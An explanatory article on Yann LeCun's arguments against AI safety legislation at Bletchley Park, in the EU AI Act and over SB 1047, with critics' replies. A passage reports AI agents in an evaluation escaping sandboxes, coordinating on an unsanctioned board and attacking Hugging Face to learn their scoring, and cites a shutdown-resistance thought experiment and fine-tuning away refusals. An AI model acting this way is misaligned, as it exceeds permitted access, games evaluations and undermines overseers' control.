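# Yann LeCun's opposition to AI safety legislation: Bletchley Park, the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

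## Who Yann LeCun is and what he argued against

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, as chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, he became the best-known scientific opponent of laws aimed at the most powerful AI models. He argued against such laws in disputes over the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI Act, and a Californian bill called SB 1047. He accepted that AI needs some law, but he objected, for several separate reasons, to laws that put duties on whoever trains a large model.

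### From Bell Labs to AMI Labs

LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and joined AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey the next year. There he worked on convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise images from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Such networks now help cars brake and doctors read scans. He has taught at New York University since 2003. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning.

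The three laureates later disagreed about where their work was leading. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that recent advances had led all three to revise their estimates of when machines would reach human levels of broad competence (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Bengio and Hinton became prominent advocates of regulation, while LeCun opposed AI safety legislation. When Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he was the only one of the three without deep worries about AI.

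He had joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he spent five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist. In those later years Meta released Llama, a family of language models that outsiders could download and build on. LeCun advocated this policy both inside and outside the company. Meta therefore had a commercial interest in the position he defended, as his opponents could fairly point out.

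LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, after the company had reorganised its AI work around a new division with its own chief scientist. SiliconANGLE (2025) linked his exit to the reorganisation and to his doubts about language models. His new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), builds what he calls world models. A world model predicts what would follow from a possible action, given a description of the present state, so that a machine can try out plans before acting. The company raised about €1 billion in early 2026.

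LeCun's politics did not change after he left Meta. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, LeCun regularly attacks. He still condemned the order. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." This suggests he was not just speaking for his employer when he was at Meta, but the evidence is not decisive because AMI Labs also favours open release and Meta is its partner.

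### What the disputed laws were about

Developers make a language model in two stages. First they train it to predict missing or following words in an enormous body of text. This training sets billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. People call a model trained this broadly a foundation model because companies can adapt it for many purposes, such as translating text or running a bank's help desk.

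The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on its own reports so that it writes in the expected form. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

A central question in all three disputes was therefore who holds the weights. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, so it can set conditions and cut users off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and alter them. LeCun and many others call this "open source", although the weights matter far more than the program code. He told senators that Llama's code was simple and not very innovative, and that the weights were the expensive part, which only large companies could produce at the time.

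A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. The category moves: GPT-4 belonged to it in 2023 and has long since dropped out. Lawmakers who want to regulate the frontier need a test that they can apply before anyone knows what a new model can do, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training, counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

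6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act applies its most demanding duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million. Llama 3.1 was therefore above the European threshold and below the Californian one. LeCun disliked that both measures impose duties on making a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

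The three disputes overlapped. Governments, companies and researchers met at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier models. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, but the argument over foundation models peaked in the negotiations of late 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

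### What he told the Senate

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, LeCun appeared before the US Senate's intelligence committee. His statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), is the fullest account of what he supported. He named two issues for AI policy, safety and access, and proposed open sharing as a way to start on both. He argued that outsiders who can examine a model will find weaknesses its makers missed, and that businesses and universities that could never afford to train a model can build on an open one. He cited as a precedent the software that runs the internet, much of which is open and which thousands of people maintain. He also said that not every model can or should be open, a qualification that his later posts tend to lack.

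He also asked for government action, writing that democracies urgently needed common standards and that he welcomed work with regulators on "transparency requirements, red teaming standards, and safety mitigations". (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails.) In the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he agrees with the principles of a bill that would make companies test their systems for harmful bias, and suggests a common industry standard for marking AI-generated images.

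The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the public should simply trust companies to test their own models. LeCun answered that this is why regulations exist, and gave as examples driving assistance in cars and AI that analyses medical images, which are both finished products with a defined job. Warner was not satisfied, and took him to mean that companies should still decide for themselves about the underlying models. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff had asked LeCun whether he wanted the law to require openness. LeCun said that open models should be neither mandatory nor "regulated out of existence".

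To explain how a company would decide that a model was safe to publish, LeCun described what Meta had done. It gave the first Llama only to researchers it had vetted, and barred commercial use. For Llama 2, it filtered the training data, and a team separate from the designers spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. Hackers at the DefCon security conference tried as well. Meta fine-tuned the model to correct the faults they found and offered rewards for reports of others. This is a serious procedure, but Meta both chose it and judged the results. LeCun also left out that the first Llama's weights had leaked onto the open internet within about a week, so the vetting had done little to restrict access to the model.

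His request for red-teaming standards is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. A standard for testing a general model applies to the developer before any product exists, which is close to what the European and Californian drafters wanted. The difference may be who enforces the standard and what happens after a failure, but he did not specify either. When asked about the EU's bill, he said he knew it too superficially to comment further.

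He was speaking for Meta as well as himself that day, and said so. His preference for regulating uses predates Llama, however. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quotes him as being "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology".

### His case in five premises

LeCun repeated five claims in hearings, interviews and many posts on X, where his tone was usually angrier. He never set them out as a numbered list.

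1. No existing design comes near human-level intelligence. In 2023 LeCun told the senators that language models could neither reason nor plan, and that no robot could do what any child quickly learns to do, clear a table and fill the dishwasher. The claim concerns present designs only. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and Manyika discuss the longer run, and LeCun has "no question" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. He has put that day one or two decades off, and on another occasion, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, possibly only five to ten years, with a design other than a language model. His view of current systems has shifted a little. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that AI mostly replays stored human knowledge, but made an exception for mathematics and software, as reported by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

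2. Engineers make a technology safe step by step, as it matures. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the urgent need to learn to control machines much smarter than people. LeCun replied that we should first have a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He compared the demand, in a post that Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reprints, to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on the control of transatlantic jets. Nobody could have made a jet safe before the turbojet existed; decades of careful engineering did it afterwards. For AI he expects the equivalent to be "objective-driven" systems, which would plan their answers within limits that their designers had built in. The history of flight is less friendly to him than it looks, because Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and federal officials were certifying aircraft long before the first jet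 airliner. He can reply that they were certifying products.

3. The law should govern products and leave research and development alone. The reasoning is that a model in a laboratory injures nobody, while a faulty braking system does, and that the agencies which supervise cars or medical devices already know what harm looks like in their field. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quotes him from October 2023 calling the regulation of AI research "incredibly counterproductive". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who testified beside him in the Senate, agreed that rules for each sector were a good place to start. But Ding placed large language models in "a murky area", since it is harder to compare their risks with those of a traditional industry. Whether a foundation model that anyone can download is a piece of research or a product is the point on which this premise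 depends.

4. Duties on model makers would end open releases. A company that has published its weights cannot see what strangers do with them, and cannot take them back. If the law makes it answer for the consequences, its lawyers will tell it to stop publishing. LeCun thinks the loss would be political as much as economic. He expects AI assistants to stand between people and nearly all the information they receive, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he ranked the concentration of that power in a few companies above every other danger from AI. Amodei starts from the same fact. In July 2023 he told Congress that a developer who releases a model openly loses all control over it, and he offered this as a reason for caution.

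5. The loudest calls for rules serve the companies that make them. The usual name for this is regulatory capture: rules made in the public's name end up protecting the firms they were meant to restrain, here by burdening smaller and more open competitors. LeCun has repeated the charge for years. On 22 November 2026, Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reported, he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that open models would become illegal. Anthropic says that it never sought a ban. The charge can also be turned round, since Meta stood to gain from light rules.

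One of these claims can be false while another is true. A company may want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger. Even if a machine of human ability arrived next year, it might still be wiser to regulate products than research. If a legislature exempted open models from a law on research, the objection to regulating research would be just as strong.

Some of LeCun's claims depend on each other. In the online discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one participant said that LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. If that reading is right, he is comfortable with publishing such models only because he expects them to stay weak. A language model that became much more capable without becoming easier to control would then weaken both his forecast and his case for openness.

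## The Bletchley Park summit: premature fears and regulatory capture

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the weeks around it, LeCun mainly argued that it was too early to worry about catastrophe and that the companies warning of one wanted rules that would protect them from competitors.

### What the governments signed

The organisers planned for around 100 participants. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to frontier AI and a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The organisers were concerned that someone might misuse a model, for instance to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and that people might lose control of an advanced system. They argued that much more powerful models could arrive soon, and that even the builders found it hard to predict what those models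 would be able to do. They left bias, disinformation and mass automation to international bodies already working on them.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories affirmed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. The declaration created no legal duty, let each country classify risks in its own way, and did not mention open-weight models.

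The companies' commitments were also voluntary. Nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, according to *Third progress report* (2024) by Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's new AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta among the companies at the session on testing. The summit therefore did not impose the kind of law that LeCun was warning about, but such laws were close. President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU was negotiating its own rules for foundation models.

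### What LeCun said and signed

In October 2023, the month before the summit, LeCun told the Financial Times that some of the big technology companies had a "superiority complex" because they argued that only they could develop AI safely. He said people had made similar arguments for controlling the internet in its early days, but it had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised. He called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous" and blamed science fiction for it. In his view, intelligence has nothing to do with a wish to dominate; otherwise Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He expected developers to control future machines by building "moral character" into them, much as laws govern people.

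At the end of the month, LeCun accused three AI leaders on X of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) lists them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, while The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei. LeCun addressed his complaint to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thought their warnings helped the lobbyists, though he did not accuse them of lobbying. He added that a demand to regulate AI research implied that the researchers were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

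He also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people eventually supported. The statement accepts that people can abuse open models, but says the same of closed ones, and argues that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. The statement is milder than LeCun's posts. Its signatories wanted to help regulators "monitor large scale AI systems", which is hard to do if the law covers only finished products. They included critics of the technology industry as well as people from Meta and the French company Mistral.

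LeCun told the Financial Times that he would take part in the summit, but it is unclear whether he did. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported beforehand that he was probably not going, and the official list of attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names only organisations. There is better evidence that he welcomed the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth quotes him as hoping that it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". LeCun was willing to have a government test frontier models, at least when the companies had agreed to it.

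### The house cat and the jet engine

LeCun had already made his comparisons with the house cat and the jets of 1925 in the Financial Times interview, where he called the debate on existential risk "very premature". He used the cat to argue that present systems are weak. His point about the jets concerned how engineers make things safe, and it would hold even if the missing design were only a few years away.

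The jet analogy is sound as a point about engineering. Frank Whittle first ran a turbojet in 1937, and no committee in 1925 could have specified how its turbine should withstand the heat. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air early in 1954. The authorities grounded the fleet, investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently. LeCun expects AI to become safe through a similar process.

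That process worked because each crash killed dozens of people, not millions, and because the authorities could keep the remaining Comets on the ground. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Fifteen years also passed between Whittle's first engine and the first jet passenger service, whereas AI companies often release a model within months of training it. The EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into a law in force, and LeCun's shortest estimate for human-level AI has been five years. A legislature that waited for the design before starting on a law could easily finish after the product had reached the public.

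The analogy also supports less than LeCun wants it to. It is a good reason not to write technical specifications for machines nobody has designed, but a much weaker reason not to make companies report what they are training, test it for known dangers, or disclose accidents. According to Digital Watch's summary of a later talk, LeCun himself credited aircraft safety to regulation as well as careful engineering.

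Bengio, Hinton and other academics had disputed the assumption behind the cat comparison, though not the comparison itself, in an open letter of 24 October 2023. They wrote that AI already surpassed people in certain domains and that new systems might show abilities nobody had programmed, as reported in The Next Web's *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023). The harms they feared ranged from cybercrime and social manipulation to human extinction. They asked companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics, and asked governments to enforce standards.

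Their reply works because a system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. A cat quickly learns how objects fall and where it can jump, but it cannot write a computer virus. A program that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them could shut down hospitals even if it could never learn to load a dishwasher. Comparing AI with a house cat may therefore be a good way to judge how far it is from human-level intelligence, but not how much damage it can do. LeCun can answer that misuse is a matter for criminal law and better defences, but he would then be arguing about who should carry the duty rather than claiming that it is too early for anyone to carry one.

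Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* made a different criticism, that he answered only the fear of extinction and passed over the bias and disinformation that existing systems already produced. It mentioned Galactica, a research assistant that Meta had taken offline in November 2022 after scientists found it inventing references. The criticism is partly unfair, since he also complained that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from present harms. At Bletchley, Max Tegmark, a physicist who had called for a pause in AI development, treated the two concerns as compatible, saying that people worried about existential risk had to support those warning of immediate harms.

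### Capabilities in 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in

When LeCun gave his interview, one could still treat the dangers of frontier models as mostly hypothetical. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has since measured how quickly they improve. Its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold in a year:

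2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

LeCun explained these results in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said he makes an exception for coding and mathematics because a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a model can improve by practice. He did not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years. METR's figures are compatible with much of this, since most of its tasks are in software, although it also found progress on work that is hard to score.

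His exception for coding nonetheless matters a great deal in a debate about safety, because banks, power grids, hospitals and the AI laboratories themselves run on software. If models are strong at coding, the harms that the 2023 letter put first could occur without a new kind of AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scoring them.

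LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run untrusted programs. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity.

With this answer he concedes that existing agents can break out of poor confinement and do damage, and that leading companies have confined them badly. In 2023 he objected to calls for regulating research because they implied that the researchers were incompetent, but three years later he was calling them incompetent himself, at least in security. The fact that the accident was preventable does not help his case against regulation, because safety rules exist to prevent such accidents. The break-in also began in a test, before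 any customer was involved, so a law covering only finished products would not have addressed its cause.

LeCun denies that the agents had purposes of their own, or that the episode is a step towards losing control of AI. He is right that METR's findings can be explained without a wish to dominate anyone. But his claim that the agents did exactly as asked is true only in a narrow sense. They were trying to succeed in an evaluation, and nobody had asked them to attack another company to do it. Russell had described this problem years earlier with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. The danger comes from a goal combined with a lack of limits, so the example of Einstein's modest habits is not relevant to it.

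LeCun has come close to this view himself. In April, at Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of the current agentic systems could predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". He concludes that engineers should build a different kind of AI. One could as reasonably conclude that companies should meet some legal standard while they are still building the current kind. An OpenAI safety researcher whom Forlini cites shared LeCun's low opinion of the laboratories' security, and called it one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

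### Regulatory capture: motives and effects

LeCun's charge of regulatory capture combines two claims, that companies exaggerate danger to hurt their competitors and that the rules they ask for would hurt those competitors. Neither claim implies the other. For example, even a sincere campaigner can produce a law that entrenches a monopoly.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. LeCun's complaint to Hinton, Bengio and Russell follows the same pattern, with the professors as the Baptists. He can accept that they are sincere, but this doesn't refute their argument, since the bootleggers' support doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The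 professors' motives are also hard to attack, as Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

The claim about effects depends on compliance costs that do not shrink with the size of the firm. If complying with a law costs $5 million, that is 5 per cent of a $100 million training budget but 50 per cent of a $10 million one. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting everyone below a threshold of computation or cost. But a threshold does not address LeCun's fear for open releases, because exempt start-ups that build on large companies' models would still suffer if those companies stopped publishing weights. Whether a particular law would cause that depends on its text.

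Casey Newton discussed the dispute during the summit in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. He presented the critics' case through an analogy that he admitted was glib. When someone invents the hammer, a government can license every buyer, or it can let anyone have a hammer and punish assault, and the second policy generally works. Newton himself argued that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that even companies challenging the biggest players were asking governments to step in. This answers LeCun's broadest statements, which treat who supports a rule as proof of its purpose, but it does not show that any given rule is harmless to competition. OpenAI and Google later joined Meta in opposing SB 1047, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading companies simply wanted such laws.

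LeCun repeated his charge of regulatory capture in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that attackers used its model Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation in response. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation.

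This was a weak answer to Murphy. LeCun dealt mainly with Anthropic's motives, but if the study was wrong, its errors mattered more. He could have pointed out that the attackers used a closed model, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack. Anthropic's defenders can respond that the company was able to notice the attackers and cut them off because it had kept the weights private.

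### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous and that the industry should slow down. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and said chief executives who warn that AI could kill everyone were running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

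These remarks are hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, because a deluded man believes what he says, and the charge implies that Amodei exaggerates to get his competitors' products outlawed and so doesn't believe all of it. LeCun repeated the charge in his November post about Amodei. Both could be true, since people often come to believe what suits them, but LeCun has offered little evidence for either view of Amodei's state of mind.

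Others found better reasons for suspicion in Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also interpreted the proposal in commercial terms. Yet Karpf agreed with Amodei that an unregulated race was likely to produce the worst outcomes. Unlike LeCun, whose distrust of Amodei leads him away from public regulation, Karpf was drawn towards it because he objected to letting the industry police itself.

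Amodei set out the legislation he wanted in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, but argues that the law must bind every company because one that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

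The measures would probably have mixed effects on competition. Risk assessments and outside tests would cost Anthropic less than a newcomer, since it already does this work. The waiting period would first affect whichever company was ahead, which by Karpf's account was Anthropic. None of these measures bans publishing weights, but a power to block training would also apply to open developers, and an official who believed that open release was itself the risk could use it against them. This concern is more specific than LeCun's accusation, and legislators could address it in the bill's wording.

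### LeCun's own interests

LeCun faced the matching charge that he was defending Meta's business. A Politico newsletter of 3 November 2023, reproduced by OpenUK (2023), noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had built closed models, tended to champion them, while Meta and other developers of open models took the other side. Meanwhile, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, was comparing fears about AI to earlier "moral panic" over video games and even bicycles, according to Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. The Decoder suggested that Meta might hope to make Llama a standard platform, as Google had done with Android, and earn money from services around it. At a Meta event four weeks after the summit, LeCun said that there was "really no commercial downside" to sharing AI, according to Verdict.

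LeCun's opinions did not necessarily come from Meta. The Decoder suggested that he might have started the company's open policy himself, and the journalist Billy Perrigo, who interviewed him, credited Meta's approach to LeCun's "spiritual leadership". In his United Nations speech, LeCun also said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take a large part in an international project to train a shared open model, but the idea "didn't quite fly". After leaving Meta, he helped start such a project, called Tapestry.

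His views on regulation did not change after the move either. In January 2026 the CFA Institute (2026) reported that he still opposed regulating research and development, and that he said regulation was necessary wherever deployed AI could greatly affect people's rights. Together with his similar statements from before Llama existed, this is good evidence that he holds these views sincerely.

LeCun has a stake in the debate. The chipmaker Nvidia is among the backers of his company, AMI Labs, which Oreskovic (2026) described as a bet against large language models. His investors gain if such models turn out to be a dead end, and he bases his calm about their dangers on the same forecast. But he held that opinion long before he had investors, and Amodei was warning Congress about AI years before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A reader who takes a long record as a sign of sincerity in one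 of them has reason to do so in the other. That still leaves the question of what the models can do.

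## The EU AI Act: regulating research or regulating products

LeCun objects to the EU's AI Act mainly because he thinks the law should regulate uses of AI, such as a medical device or a hiring tool, and leave the underlying general technology alone. This objection would apply even if every company asking for rules were sincere. In June 2023 he told the BBC, whose report 21st Century Chronicle reprinted, that he was not against regulation, but that each application needed its own rules.

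Most of the Act regulates products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the "high-risk" uses. The seller of such a system must meet the requirements regardless of which model the system uses. LeCun objected to a smaller group of rules, which apply to the companies that make the models.

### The motor and the programming language

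Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's first deep-learning team, made the argument on LeCun's behalf as well as his own. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) classed a foundation model as a technology, and a chat website or medical device built on it as an application. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) uses the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and this would stop the production of blenders as well as bombs. An inspector also cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

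Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, compared language models to the programming language C. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, he pointed out that people write malicious software in C, yet governments ban the malware, not the language. He regarded language models as a more abstract way of programming computers and saw nothing in their behaviour that called for different rules.

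The argument works well for hiring. Whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants unfairly depends heavily on its instructions, the records it processes and how the employer uses its ranking, none of which the model's maker controls.

Bengio, Hinton, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others argued in an open letter, quoted in The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame*, that only the maker of a foundation model can see its training data and likely weaknesses. A law that covered only products, they wrote, would therefore turn small European firms into "liability magnets" for faults they could not detect. A blender company can test a motor on a bench far more thoroughly than a ten-person software firm can test a foundation model.

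### A weapon with no product in between

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous virus and explain why a step failed. A stranger downloads it, fine-tunes away its refusals and runs it at home. Nobody has sold a product, so a product regulator has nothing to inspect, and nobody could control the model once it was released.

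Ng concedes that no one knows how to make a model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses, and that open models have no known defence against fine-tuning for such uses. He concludes that it would be unfair to hold the maker liable. That is a fair objection to a law that requires a model to be harmless, but a weaker one to a law that requires the maker to test for a few extreme dangers and hold back a model that fails.

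Mensch proposed banning the harmful use and strengthening the defences. Governments already punish people who make biological weapons, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. These measures would help regardless of what the law required of model makers. But a ban deters only people who fear punishment, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

The motor is also a poor comparison for this case. It is a minor, replaceable part of a bomb, and the bomb's maker still needs explosives and the knowledge to use them. The model in the example supplies that knowledge. European law already controls some general-purpose goods for similar reasons. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, but the EU restricts the sale of concentrated ammonium nitrate to the general public because people have made bombs with it. Legislators tend to regulate an ingredient when it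 contributes a lot to the harm and later controls are unreliable.

LeCun answers that the example is unrealistic. In his June 2026 speech to the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribes, he called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes "very widely overstated". If he is right, the hard case does not need to be resolved yet. But his argument then depends on what models can do, which someone has to measure before each release. In the BBC interview, he had said that a powerful AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, but an open-weight model has no such switch.

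### How rules for models entered the Act

LeCun entered the debate over the Act on 30 June 2023, two weeks after the European Parliament adopted its version, by signing an open letter with executives from companies including Renault and the Spanish telecoms firm Cellnex. The signatories warned that high compliance costs and disproportionate liability could drive innovative companies abroad, Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters. Dragos Tudorache, who helped lead the drafting in Parliament, replied that they had not read the text carefully and that it already included their suggestions.

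Cédric O, France's former digital minister and one of the letter's organisers, complained more specifically that Parliament had moved from regulating risks to regulating a technology, "which was not in the initial text".

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. By then O was an adviser to Mistral, and Germany had its own national champion, Aleph Alpha. The Innovator reported the cynics' view that these governments had liked regulation only while it seemed likely to hold back large foreign companies. O argued that the rules would leave European companies with worse models than their competitors. Bengio, Hinton and Marcus replied that the rules would affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide, and that voluntary codes would fail if even one company released an unsafe model. Spain, which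 was chairing the talks between governments, proposed tiers, with the heaviest duties for the largest developers. The negotiators agreed on a version of this on the night of 8 December.

Within days LeCun complained on X that the rules for foundation models had been "added late in the text". Marcus called this a flagrant lie in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*. He wrote that the first mention came from the French government in mid-May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released.

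The successive drafts support parts of both claims:

| Date | Text | Duties for makers of general models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None specific to them |
| May 2022 | Draft by France, then chairing the Council | First duties for "general-purpose AI systems" |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Adapted high-risk requirements, if others might put the system to a high-risk use |
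| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk reduction, independent testing and documentation for all foundation models |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Documentation and copyright duties for most; risk assessment, testing and incident reports above 10²⁵ FLOP |

Marcus is right about the most important date. France proposed duties for general-purpose systems 19 months before the deal, and Slovenia had suggested leaving those systems out of the law even earlier, in November 2021. LeCun himself signed the June letter, which also makes it hard to present the rules as a surprise in December.

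LeCun is right that the Commission had proposed no such rules and that the form of the rules changed late. The Council's 2022 text still tied duties to uses, so a maker could avoid them by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. Parliament's version was the first of these positions to put duties on the model itself, and negotiators added the computing threshold only in the last weeks. O's complaint in June had been accurate on this point, but LeCun's shorter version was misleading.

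Marcus did not show that LeCun lied. LeCun had told the BBC that he was no expert on the legislation, and he told American senators much the same in September. He was more likely careless, though that still reflects poorly on someone campaigning against the law.

### What the final text does to research

LeCun was at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in May 2024, the week the Act received its final approval. He said the big question was "should research and development in AI be regulated?" He told CNN, for its article *Big Tech execs say Europe's new AI law could harm innovation*, that the Act had clauses regulating research and development, and that this was a bad idea.

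The Act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a model of any size to study it, and a company can build and discard prototypes, without any obligations under the rules for models.

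A company training a frontier model for release, by contrast, has obligations during training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as beginning at the start of its large pre-training run, and the company must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The company should estimate the computation before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though training may continue for months.

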